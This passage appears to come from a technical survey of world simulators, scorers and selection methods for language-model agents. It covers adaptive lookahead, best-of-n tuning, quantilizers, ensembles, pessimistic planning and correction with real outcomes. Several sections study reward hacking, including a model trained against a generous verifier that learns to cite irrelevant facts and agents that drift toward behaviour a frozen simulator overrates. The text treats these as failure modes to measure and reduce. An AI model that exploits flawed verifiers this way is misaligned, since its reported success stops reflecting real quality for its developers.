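*Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose a new horizon, which can be zero, before each action. In the training-free version, a prompted model picks the horizon, simulates that many steps and reflects on the result before it acts. The trained version adds a small network that predicts the horizon.

Recordings of expert behaviour don't say how far the agent should have looked ahead, so the researchers construct this label. They show the agent simulated futures τₖ of different lengths k, and choose the k that maximises

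log p(a* | s, τₖ) − λk.

The first term is high when the simulated future makes the agent likely to take the expert's action a* in state s. The second term subtracts λ for each simulated step. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy and the horizon together, using a reward that includes a similar penalty.

The table gives success rates in percent for Qwen3-8B. ReAct is a standard prompt that alternates reasoning and acting, without a simulator.

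| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld, unseen tasks | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 19.3 | 8.6 | 18.6 |
| RAP | 28.6 | 27.1 | 12.4 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, training-free | 41.4 | 19.9 | 25.3 |
| Fine-tuning on expert actions | 70.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Imagine-then-Plan, trained | 88.6 | 57.0 | 68.1 |

It is unclear how much of the trained version's lead comes from adaptive lookahead and how much from reinforcement learning, which none of the trained baselines in the main comparison used. Without its reinforcement-learning stage, the trained version solved 71.4% of ALFWorld tasks, about as many as ordinary fine-tuning did.

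A comparison of horizons gives more direct evidence. With a fixed horizon, success rose as the horizon grew to a moderate length and then fell. The adaptive agent succeeded more often with fewer tokens, and it also did better than agents that picked their horizons at random. On ALFWorld, the predicted facts became less accurate as the horizon grew, and success peaked at three steps. The agent follows one imagined path instead of selecting the best of many, so accumulated model error explains this decline more simply than exploitation does.

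The penalty λk increases with simulation length, whether or not the prediction is reliable. The trained agent can still learn to avoid unreliable simulations, because they lead to failures and lower rewards, but it needs an environment where it can fail many times, which rules out a live shop.

The training-free version also depends heavily on its simulator. It was one of two existing methods that Zhang and colleagues compared, and with the agent's own model as the simulator, it solved fewer tasks than an agent without a simulator in seven of eight settings. Liu and colleagues usually trained a simulator on recorded steps from the environment. When they replaced this simulator with DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model without that training, the training-free agent did noticeably worse.

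### Tuning how hard best-of-n selects

When an agent compares finished attempts, there is no horizon to shorten, but a developer can limit n. Khalaf and colleagues present HedgeTune, a method for finding the best n from a sample of candidates with known scores and true values. It replaces each score with u, the fraction of candidates that score lower. Let T(u) be the average true value of candidates at that level. Best-of-n picks level u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, so the average true value of its choices stops rising when

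∫₀¹ T(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0.

In the earlier example, where the top-scoring 1% of attempts are wrong, T(u) is 1 for u between 0.69 and 0.99 and 0 elsewhere. The solution is n = 10, the peak in the earlier table.

HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and for very large λ the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. At the best λ, score and true value are no longer correlated among the selected candidates, and raising λ further lowers true value.

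The researchers tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt. They defined a true reward that matched the scorer except in the top 5% of scores, where it fell as the score rose. With about 50 candidates, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on a larger one's choices, often with a quarter of the labels wrong. With tuned settings, selection reached the peak of the true reward and avoided the later decline. When a reward model was misleading throughout, the best setting was λ = 0.

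A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits selection even when the point where more selection starts to make results worse is unknown. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the policy's outputs. No output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the policy, so an error that causes an average loss of d under the policy can cause an average loss of at most d/q under the quantilizer. An agent can approximate this by sampling many attempts and choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction.

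| Share to choose from (q) | Success in the example |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 97% |
| 0.10 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0% |

With q fixed, drawing more attempts makes the approximation more accurate without making the selection stricter. At q = 0.10, the agent could draw 256 attempts and still succeed 90% of the time, compared with 8% for ordinary best-of-256. But at q = 0.01 it never succeeds, so the developer still needs some idea of how common the top-scored errors are.

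HedgeTune needs more information, and its equation can have several solutions when true value reverses direction more than once as n grows. The best n also depends on the policy, the scorer and the mix of tasks. An n tuned on easy purchases may be too high for hard ones, where correct attempts are rarer.

### Ensembles of simulators

In control, planners often measure uncertainty by training several simulators and comparing their predictions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), in which each neural network in an ensemble predicts a probability distribution over the next state. The spread of one network's distribution represents randomness in the environment, while disagreement between networks indicates what they haven't learned.

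To score a sequence of actions, PETS starts N simulated copies of the current state, called particles. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a version that randomly assigns each particle to one network for the whole sequence. As *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) explains, the network samples each next state from its own previous prediction, and every particle gets a reward based on its full path. Averaging the rewards gives

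score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ r(sₜⁱ, aₜ),

where sₜⁱ is particle i's state at step t. A plan that exploits one network's error gets a high reward only from the particles that use that network.

On Half-cheetah, PETS needed 1/8 as much experience as one leading method without a simulator and 1/125 as much as another, but this comparison measures the benefit of the whole system, not just the ensemble. The Wall experiment is more specific because it tested a penalty for disagreement among five simulators. The penalty raised success, but by less than the round-trip check did.

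How much an ensemble helps depends on how far its members' errors are correlated. If each error has variance 1 and any two have correlation ρ, the average of K members has an error variance of

ρ + (1 − ρ)/K.

The table applies this to the earlier Gaussian example with 16 candidates.

| Scorer | Error variance | True value of the choice | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
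| Five members, ρ = 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| Five members, ρ = 0.8 | 0.84 | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| Unlimited members, ρ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.32 | 1.05 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited ensemble removes only a sixth of the overestimation. Disagreement among the members also understates the error, because it reflects only the part they don't share.

### Why samples from one language model are a weak ensemble

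An easy way to build an ensemble for a language-model agent is to ask the same model for several predictions or scores. These share the same weights, so they differ only because the model samples its words at random. If a simulator consistently misreads "from $19", its samples can all agree on the same wrong price. Separately trained simulators can also disagree about a page because the training data didn't determine what it contains.

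A simulator's predictions can also vary when the simulator is reliable. A shop may show different products on each visit, and a good simulator should then give different predictions.

Averaging sampled scores reduces random scoring errors, as it did in the tree search of Koh and colleagues. But in Chen and Chen's tests, Llama-8B's simulations described every move to the agent's current location as successful, a mistake that more samples would probably have repeated.

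Separately trained scorers are a closer match for PETS. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) ranked responses by the lowest score in an ensemble, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. Both rules reduced the harm from best-of-n with many candidates. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward-model ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because all the members share some errors. Ensembles did better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

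Such diversity is expensive because few developers can pretrain five language models, though they could train five small networks for a robot. Using models from different companies avoids that cost, but those models learned from much of the same text. Combining different kinds of evidence may be more effective, as Jain and colleagues did with generated tests and a model that read the attempts.

### Showing the agent only confident predictions

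WorldEvolver, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, measures uncertainty without an ensemble. It retrieves similar past steps and written rules to help a language model predict the result of a drafted action, then calculates a confidence score from the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that the model gave to the n tokens of its prediction:

q = exp[(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ].

If q reaches a threshold, the agent reads the prediction before choosing its final action. Otherwise, it chooses without one.

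The tests ran each language model in two agent designs on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks, for a total of 448 combinations of task and design. The table shows how many of these the agent solved in at least one of five attempts, calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Model | No simulator | WorldEvolver, all predictions | WorldEvolver, confident predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 145 | 152 | 164 |
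| GPT-5.4-mini | 246 | 230 | 245 |

In all eight settings, agents solved more tasks with filtered predictions than when they were shown every prediction. For GPT-5.4-mini, however, filtering mostly undid the harm from the unfiltered predictions. Compared with using no simulator, the filtered version solved two more tasks with ReAct on ALFWorld and three more with ReflAct on ScienceWorld, but two fewer with ReAct on ScienceWorld and four fewer with ReflAct on ALFWorld. The confidence intervals overlapped in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini already predicts many results well enough from its own knowledge, which leaves less for a simulator to add.

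Averaging confidence over tokens can hide uncertainty about the one detail that matters on a page. Suppose a predicted page has 400 tokens, and the model gives each a probability of 0.99 except for the price, which gets 0.20. The confidence is then 0.986, compared with 0.990 if the price also got 0.99. No practical threshold would separate the two. A page with the wrong price would also pass if the model gave that price a high probability.

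Zhang and colleagues note that token probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, and that the link between confidence and accuracy varies between models and environments. Their agent checks a single drafted action, so the experiment doesn't test an agent that compares forty listings, where the simulator would have many more chances to make a confident mistake.

### Penalising uncertain plans

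Pessimistic methods go further and lower the score of an uncertain option. Suppose U(a) is an upper limit on the size of the error for plan a, so that |P(a) − T(a)| ≤ U(a). A pessimistic planner chooses the plan c with the highest P(a) − U(a). If b is the truly best plan, then

T(c) ≥ P(c) − U(c) ≥ P(b) − U(b) ≥ T(b) − 2U(b).

A pessimistic planner loses at most 2U(b), where U(b) is the uncertainty about the best plan, b. An ordinary planner can lose up to U(b) + U(c), where c is the plan it chose, perhaps because of a large error. Pessimism removes the U(c) term, so uncertainty about other plans no longer increases the possible loss.

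*MOPO* (2020) applies this idea to a policy that learns from a fixed set of recordings. It replaces the reward for each simulated step with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the simulator's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper proves that the learned policy does about as well as any policy that stays where u is small. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses a similar penalty to train policies for real robots.

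Unlike MOPO, *MOReL* (2020) divides actions into known and unknown ones, as *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. An unknown action sends the simulation to a permanent halt state with a reward of −κ. In practice, an action counts as unknown if any two members of an ensemble predict next states further apart than a threshold, according to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

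Both methods need an uncertainty measure that is large wherever the simulator is wrong, and such a measure is difficult to build for text. Comparing the wording of predictions is unreliable because two descriptions of the same page may share few words, and two nearly identical pages may differ only in whether the disk holds 512 GB or 128 GB. An agent could instead compare the predicted price and capacity, but someone would have to choose in advance which details matter. If every simulator makes the same error about the listing, u is zero and the penalty disappears.

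### A pessimistic version of best-of-n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) developed a form of pessimism that limits how much a high score can raise a candidate's chance of selection. It doesn't need an uncertainty estimate for each candidate.

1. Draw n candidates from the policy and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight w = max{(score − t)/β, 0}, with t set so that the weights average 1.
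3. Go through the candidates in order and accept each with probability w/M, where M is the weight of a candidate with the highest possible score.
4. Return the first accepted candidate, or one extra draw from the policy if none is accepted.

The weight is roughly the factor by which selection changes a candidate's probability. Increasing β makes the choice depend less on the highest scores and stay closer to the policy.

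Suppose the misleading 1% of attempts in the worked example score 1.0, the correct ones 0.9 and the other wrong ones 0.2. With β = 0.1, the threshold t is 0.58. A misleading attempt becomes 4.2 times as likely, a correct one becomes 3.2 times as likely, and the other wrong ones are never chosen. The agent succeeds about 96% of the time, and drawing more attempts doesn't lower that rate.

The guarantee depends on two quantities. One is ε², the scorer's average squared error on attempts from the policy. The other is coverage, written C, which measures how much a better policy would have to change the probabilities of the agent's attempts. For a policy that produces only the agent's correct attempts, C is 1 divided by their share, or 3.3 here. With enough candidates, the loss compared with that better policy is at most a constant times

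√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β.

Setting β to √(ε²/C) makes all three terms equal to √(Cε²). Huang and colleagues prove that no method using the same information can guarantee a loss smaller by more than a constant factor. The corresponding limit for ordinary best-of-n contains the term √(nε²), which grows with n.

In the example, ε² is about 0.04, so the formula gives a β of about 0.11. At β = 0.01, success would fall to 87%, and below 0.001 the agent would accept only misleading attempts. The developer therefore has to choose β instead of n, and the best β depends on the scorer's error and the coverage, which the developer usually doesn't know. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, C is 10,000 and the guarantee is very weak.

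The researchers compared the pessimistic method with ordinary best-of-n on maths and science questions, using Phi-3-Mini as the policy and four reward models. Each question had up to 8,192 candidate answers. The difference was clearest with the smallest reward model on GSM8K, which contains school maths problems. Best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%, a gain within the margin of error.

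The pessimistic version had the higher average in eight of the 12 combinations of reward model and benchmark, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic version, because the researchers picked its best β and left n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect that best-of-n did well because each answer was either right or wrong. In that case, their theory predicts that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is already nearly optimal.

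MOPO penalises individual steps where the simulator seems unreliable. Pessimistic best-of-n doesn't use such information, so it treats an excellent attempt and an overrated one alike if they have the same score. It also helps mainly when there are very many candidates, and coding agents rarely sample that many.

### When a verifier errs on the generous side

Whether a verifier tends to score too high or too low also matters, at least in training. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) used verifiers with different flaws to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision, so they knew the true quality of every explanation.

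One verifier checked whether the cited facts were enough to justify the decision, but not whether they were all relevant. The model learned to cite almost every fact, for example citing eight when only three mattered. Its average score from this verifier reached 0.94, while true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training with the exact reward raised true quality to 0.87.

The researchers measured each verifier's selection error s, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. With u as the share of training steps that gave the model something to learn from, the loss in true quality was roughly

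loss ≈ b · s · u.

The factor b was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers, which score too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, so optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of ranking error. A replication with different software and models supports the direction of this effect better than its size. It found a ratio of 3.2, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The verifier that ignored irrelevant facts did damage in all ten replication runs, though much less than in the original runs.

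Arunkumar and colleagues recommend pessimistic verifiers when a developer has to choose, but their evidence concerns training, where an optimistic verifier rewards a bad habit and the model then produces it more often. Best-of-n does not change the model and depends only on how the verifier ranks the attempts, so selection error is the more relevant measure for search. However, an average over ordinary pairs can miss a rare error at the top of the ranking.

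### When caution costs more than it saves

Many pessimistic methods assume that a model is most wrong where it has little data. Segan, Pysher and colleagues (*Searching Beyond the Data*, 2026) tested this assumption in *Heroes of the Storm*, a video game in which two teams take turns drafting five characters each before a match. They trained a value function on about 1.9 million recorded drafts to predict which team would win, and used Monte Carlo tree search to choose characters.

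The search often chose character combinations that were rare in the training data. In 63% of its teams, at least one trio had appeared fewer than 25 times, compared with 5% of human teams. But on 260,539 later games, the value function overrated rare human teams no more than common ones. For the 10% of teams whose combinations it rated highest, it overestimated win probability by about 1.4 percentage points. This is the usual effect of selecting high estimates, and it was equally large for rare and common teams.

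Only about 5% of the teams the search produced had appeared in the training data, so the researchers used the same data to build simulated worlds in which every team had a known true value. They generated new match results in these worlds, trained a new value function on those results and ran the search again. The search did not systematically overestimate its teams, as its estimates were on average 0.6 points below the true values, with a 95% interval from 1.8 below to 0.2 above.

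The researchers then tested a rule forbidding choices that create a rare trio. The table gives the average effect of several changes on the true chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Give the search the true value of every team | +1.6 |
| Forbid rare trios, with the newly trained value function | −2.7 |
| Forbid rare trios, when the search knows the true values | −3.0 |
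| Subtract the disagreement among 20 value functions | −0.2 |

The search still lost 1.6 points because the value function's errors made it miss better teams. The rule caused a larger loss of 3.0 points even for a search with perfect knowledge, so it must have removed many good teams. In most other versions of the simulated worlds, the loss from the rule was between 2.2 and 2.7 points.

The penalty for disagreement barely changed what the search did. With the penalty, 71% to 72% of its teams had a rare trio, compared with 71% without it. Existing pessimistic training methods did worse, and two that stayed close to human choices scored about 19 points lower than the search.

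Caution reduced performance less when the agent had trained under it. Segan and colleagues trained eight policies with the rule in force and eight without it. Imposing the rule during drafting lowered performance by 1.1 points for the policies trained with it and by 2.6 points for the others. When search used a policy trained with the rule, 99.7% of its teams contained no rare trios, with no detectable loss compared with an unrestricted policy.

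The tests on real games cover only teams that people chose, and the simulated worlds may understate the errors on teams that only a search would choose. The search also rarely went beyond the training data, since only one of its 17,200 teams contained a trio that had never appeared there. The researchers estimate that the rule's benefits would match its drawbacks if rare teams were about 4.5 points worse than the value function predicts, but the real games suggest a difference of at most 2 points.

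The value function was also unusually well made. An earlier version used input statistics that included the results of the games it was learning to predict. That version was overconfident, and searching with it raised the predicted score while independent judges rated the teams lower. A prompted scorer for web pages has had no comparable training on real outcomes, so the drafting result doesn't show that its errors are harmless, though it does show that unfamiliarity can be the wrong thing to penalise. For example, a listing marked "from $19" is an ordinary page, so a rule against unusual pages wouldn't exclude it.

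## Does correction with real outcomes help language-model agents?

Correction with real outcomes usually helps language-model agents. It can fix errors that short horizons, ensembles and pessimism miss, such as a confident misreading of an ordinary listing. It seems to work best when real outcomes are used to check the options that the agent's training or search favours. Most of the evidence comes from training agents inside a simulator, not from search while the agent is choosing an action.

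### The Dyna loop

The idea goes back to Dyna, a design for learning agents. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described a single process that alternates between the world and a learned model of it. The loop runs as follows.

1. Act in the real environment.
2. Record the state, the action and the result.
3. Update the simulator with the new record.
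4. Plan, or train the policy, inside the simulator.
5. Act again.

In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), Sutton accepted that the learned models would be "ofttimes incorrect". Dyna can tolerate these errors because an agent that acts on an overestimate soon records the true result.

Data from the agent's own choices is valuable because an attempt chosen for its high score is more likely than a random one to have a score that is too high. In the worked example where 1% of attempts get an undeserved top score, checking a random attempt finds such an error 1% of the time, while checking the attempt that best-of-64 selects finds one 47% of the time.

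The loop is much worse at correcting underestimates. If the simulator wrongly predicts that the best disk is out of stock, the agent never opens that page and never records that the disk is available. The agent has to try some low-scoring options to find these errors.

### A grasp that worked only in the simulator

In a robotics result from August 2026, the loop removed a specific error. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a small neural network to improve plans by revising each one eight times. For each revision, the network uses the predicted value of the plan's outcome and the direction in which small changes would improve that value. It trained entirely inside a frozen simulator.

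In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube to a target position. In some failed plans made with the simulator LeWorldModel, the arm's grasp missed the cube, although the simulator had predicted that the cube would attach to the arm. A better search could not have helped, because these plans already looked successful in the simulator.

Sommer and Schilling ran the trained planners in the benchmark environment and collected 3,600 episodes, including the failures. They mixed these equally with the original expert recordings, fine-tuned the simulator and retrained the planner. They did the same with a second simulator, PLDM.

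| Simulator | Success before | Success after | Rescaled before | Rescaled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

A baseline that does nothing succeeds in 56% of the episodes, so the rescaled figures give the planner's gain over this baseline as a share of the remaining 44%. They are calculated from the same runs, not from a harder set of tasks.

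The researchers ran two rounds of correction and used separate validation tasks to choose which round to report for each simulator. They chose the first round for LeWorldModel and the second for PLDM, whose validation success was 83.3% after the first round and 90.3% after the second. With 150 test episodes per planner, the gains amount to three or four episodes for LeWorldModel and twelve for PLDM.

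The false grasps also became much rarer with LeWorldModel, which supports the explanation. But the experiment has no comparison with an equal amount of new data from another source, so it can't show how much of the gain came from using the planner's own failures.

### Training web agents on imagined pages

*DynaWeb* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this loop to train an 8-billion-parameter web agent. The agent practises on simulated pages because practice on live sites is slow and risky.

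The simulator is a fine-tuned GPT-oss-120b. It reads each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's elements. It predicts what an action would change, then writes out the next page. Each imagined sequence starts from a state in a real recording and lasts at most five steps. A model then judges whether the agent has completed the task and gives a reward of 0 or 1. The researchers replace a random half of the imagined sequences with real expert recordings.

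This training raised average success on WebArena from 15.8% to 31.0%. On WebVoyager, a benchmark of live websites, it raised the average over 13 sites from 28.5% to 35.4%. Ding and colleagues also varied the main parts of the design.

- **Real data:** With imagined sequences alone, the agent did worse than one that had only imitated recordings. Success rose substantially when real recordings made up about 40% of the data, and larger shares added little.
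- **Length:** Success peaked with imagined sequences of four or five steps.
- **Simulator training:** With a prompted GPT-oss-120b as the simulator, success was 20.9% on WebArena and 28.6% on WebVoyager, almost no gain on the live sites.

The trained simulator matched 97% of changes that affected only part of a page. About 36% of actions loaded a substantially different page, and a GPT-5 judge rated around 12% of the predictions for these actions completely wrong, which is about 4% of all steps. If these errors were independent, about a fifth of five-step sequences would contain at least one.

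The real recordings stabilize the agent's training, but they don't correct the simulator, which was trained once on an existing dataset. They record what experts did, so they don't show what happens when the agent acts on one of the simulator's errors. For example, if the agent learned to buy from listings priced "from $19", the recordings would show better purchases but not the result of buying from those listings.

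### A simulator that learns from the agent's visits

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the full loop. Llama-3.3-70B attempts 1,516 tasks on live websites, judges its own attempts and trains on those it accepts. Recordings of the attempts are also used to train a second copy of the model to predict the next page. After two rounds, this simulator is used to generate attempts of up to seven steps at tasks the agent had failed. The final agent trains on accepted attempts from both the live websites and the simulator.

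| Agent | WebVoyager (473 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (53 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.0% | 18.9% |
| One round of real attempts | 38.7% | 15.1% |
| Three rounds of real attempts | 38.7% | 17.0% |
| Synthetic attempts without a simulator | 39.0% | 18.9% |
| Synthetic attempts with the trained simulator | 42.5% | 22.6% |
| The same agent, looking one step ahead | 46.2% | 28.3% |
| The same agent, looking two steps ahead | 51.4% | 24.5% |

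Using the trained simulator gained about 17 tasks on WebVoyager over synthetic attempts made without one. The simulator also helped when the agent was choosing an action. The same agent reached 44.6% on WebVoyager using WebDreamer's method with GPT-4o as the simulator, which is below both lookahead results in the table. A second simulated step helped on WebVoyager, unlike in WebDreamer's own test, but the agent completed two fewer tasks with it on Mind2Web-Live.

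Adding more real recordings improved short-range predictions most. Between the first and second rounds, GPT-4o's overall rating of the simulated pages rose from 51% to 73% for predictions one step ahead, but went from 46% to 45% for predictions three steps ahead.

Fang and colleagues train the simulator on recorded attempts that Llama accepted as successful, whereas Sommer and Schilling also kept failures. This choice probably limits the correction in Fang and colleagues' simulator, because its training data include few of the failures that would reveal overrated actions.

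Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages do little harm in training, because the agent needs to learn flexible behaviour, not predict pages exactly. DynaWeb's poor results from training on imagined experience alone seem to contradict this. The argument and the results can be reconciled if invented pages are often harmless but false reports of success damage training.

### Which errors reach the learner?

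Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Which World-Model Errors Matter for Training Language Agents?*, provide evidence for that distinction. They trained a Qwen2.5-7B agent on WebShop, where they could run any attempt in both the simulator and the actual benchmark. In 512 simulated attempts, the clickable options differed from the real ones 456 times, but the final success label was wrong only 11 times.

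To isolate the effect of those labels, they continued training from one checkpoint with either real or simulated rewards. The agent saw simulated pages in both cases. After 30 more updates, it solved 60.0% of the test tasks with real rewards and 51.0% with simulated ones.

A wrong label affects training through a comparison with other attempts. The agent learns by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples eight attempts at each task. If rᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, attempt i gets the advantage

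Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero.

Suppose an agent makes eight equally long attempts at a task and buys the wrong disk each time. If the simulator labels one attempt a success, that attempt gets an advantage of about 2.5 and the others get −0.35. If it labels all eight as successes, every advantage is zero, so the eight wrong labels do less damage than the single wrong label.

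Mao and colleagues replayed 9,216 simulated attempts from nine checkpoints, in 1,152 groups of eight. The simulator had mislabelled between 4.4% and 14.0% of the attempts from each checkpoint. These errors affected 434 groups and changed the advantages in 422 of them. In the other 12, all eight labels were wrong in the same direction.

Most errors were false successes, and correcting these alone removed 72% to 90% of the distortion in the advantages. Training purely in the simulator raised false successes from 37 to 131 per 1,024 attempts between updates 30 and 75, while false failures stayed between 8 and 12. The simulator was frozen, so the agent was moving towards behaviour that the simulator overrates, as one would expect if it were exploiting the simulator's errors. The agent's true success also rose during part of this period, so some of the increase may reflect more completed purchases.

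The balance was different in replayed ALFWorld attempts, where false failures outnumbered false successes by 97 to 45. Checking only reported successes would therefore miss most of the errors.

### Mixing real and simulated practice

Mao and colleagues also compared ways of dividing training between the two environments. Each group is one task with eight attempts.

| Training schedule | Groups run in the real benchmark | Success after 150 updates |
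|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 0 | 56.5% |
| Real benchmark only | 2,400 | 63.5% |
| Random half real from the start | 1,200 | 61.0% |
| 75 real updates, then simulator | 1,200 | 58.5% |
| 30 real updates, then a decreasing real share | 1,440 | 64.5% |
| 30 real updates, then an increasing real share | 1,440 | 67.0% |
| 30 real updates, then a random half | 1,440 | 68.5% |

The last three schedules used 40% fewer real groups than purely real training and still did better. But purely real training reached 66.0% at update 90, after the same number of real groups (1,440), and then declined. The best mixture solved only five more tasks out of 200 than that checkpoint, and each schedule had only one run. The case for mixing is therefore weaker than it appears from the final scores, although a developer would need hindsight to stop at the right update.

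### What to check when real execution is scarce

Mao and colleagues check the groups whose advantages they expect to change most, rather than the labels most likely to be wrong.

1. A small text classifier estimates the probability that each simulated attempt would really succeed.
2. A program draws 128 hypothetical sets of true labels from these probabilities.
3. For each set, it calculates how far the group's advantages would move from their simulated values, and averages the results.
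4. The researchers run the four groups with the highest averages, out of 16, in the real benchmark and replace their labels.

They compared this rule with others over 45 updates, starting from an agent trained only in the simulator.

| Groups checked | 200 test tasks | 500 development tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.5% | 55.0% |
| Largest spread of simulated rewards | 56.5% | 58.6% |
| Labels most likely to be wrong | 59.5% | 58.2% |
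| Largest expected change in advantages | 61.0% | 62.0% |

When training began from the original language model, the new rule beat random checks in all three runs, by an average of 2.5 points on the test tasks and 3.0 on the development tasks. Its advantage is less certain in other comparisons. On 500 tasks reserved for a final comparison, a version of the rule that treated rewards differently scored 66.4%, against 64.4% for random checks, a difference that could be due to chance. When only two groups were checked per update, random checks did better on the test tasks, scoring 62.0% against 59.5% for the rule.

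Collecting the classifier's 13,248 training labels took up to 99,197 real actions, about three times as many as the checks in one full training run. But a developer can reuse the classifier, and a version trained on 1,024 labels also did better than random checks. A more accurate classifier isn't necessarily more useful. With one that was 17 points more accurate, the agent solved 56.0% of the test tasks, compared with 58.5% with the simpler one.

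### Recalibrating the simulated rewards

A few real runs can also correct the simulated scores of unchecked attempts. WMRL, a method that Mao and colleagues adapted to WebShop, fits a curve from simulated scores to real outcomes on the checked attempts. It then uses the curve to correct the scores of the unchecked attempts and adjusts the weight of the checked groups in training.

The curve never reverses the order of two scores, so it would not make best-of-n select a lower-scored disk. But it can change what an agent learns. If scores of 0, 0.8 and 1 become 0, 0.2 and 1, the middle attempt drops from above the group's average to below it, so training discourages that attempt instead of encouraging it.

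The benefit depended on which groups the researchers checked. Without the curve and the weighting, success with random checks fell from 54.5% to 47.0%, but success with targeted checks rose from 59.5% to 65.0%. These are single runs, so they mainly show that recalibration isn't a safe default.

Real outcomes can also go directly into a simulator's prompt, which can change the ranking of its predictions. Lin, Wang and colleagues did this for an agent that proposes changes to language-model training, in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). Testing a proposal requires training a model, and they estimate that real rewards for 25,600 proposals would cost over $16 million.

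Their agent therefore learns from a frozen GPT-6-sol, which acts as both simulator and scorer by predicting each proposal's gain from records of real experiments. The standard setup starts with 100 records. Three times during training, the researchers run proposals that the simulator rates highly and add the results to the records, adding 100 in total.

The table compares ways of choosing the second hundred. The gain is the average reduction in prediction error on new text, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

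| Second hundred records | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Random records added before training | 14.76 |
| Random proposals from the current agent | 10.84 |
| Top-rated proposals from the current agent | 17.06 |

Random proposals from the agent did worse than records gathered in advance, so data from the agent wasn't enough by itself. Lin and colleagues suggest that random checks miss the overrated changes that training is about to reinforce, or add misleading records.

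Without new records, the simulator's accuracy on pairs of proposals fell from 72% at step 16 to 37% at step 128, which is worse than chance, while the corrected simulator remained at 61%. Accuracy this far below 50% suggests that the agent had concentrated on proposals the simulator overrates, since a simulator that merely lacked information should drift towards 50%.

Each simulator ranked proposals from its own agent, so differences in accuracy could partly reflect differences in the proposals. But when Lin and colleagues scored the corrected agent's proposals at step 96 with only the original records, accuracy fell from 61% to 46%, so the added records improved accuracy even on the same proposals.

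In one case, the simulator predicted a clear gain from an optimiser change for NanoChat, a small language model, but the change actually made performance worse. The change's share of the agent's NanoChat proposals grew from 30% to 79% without correction, but fell to 8% with it.

### Partial substitutes for the environment

A coding agent can often get a real result by running tests, although wrong programs sometimes pass them. A simulator written as code can also be checked against real results, because a result that contradicts the program can expose a faulty rule. Planning with the verified program of Schwoebel and colleagues worked as well as planning with the true environment, but the program needed complete written rules. WorldCoder, an earlier system, builds its simulator by writing code and interacting with the environment.

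Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, combine a prompted language model with a small network trained on true state changes. Their tasks consist of linked items, such as steps in a workflow, each with a status such as "pending" or "completed". Before the agent acts, both models predict which statuses will change. If A and B are the two predicted sets of changes, their agreement is

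|A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If the language model predicts that an action will complete one step and activate another, but the network predicts only the first change, their agreement is 0.5. Moderate agreement raises the action's estimated risk, and low agreement makes the language model re-evaluate its prediction or its action.

This test compares two predictions of the result, one of them from a model that has learned from true outcomes. The round-trip check instead recovers the action from the predicted states. This test could catch the $19 disk only if the network had learned to predict the price for each capacity.

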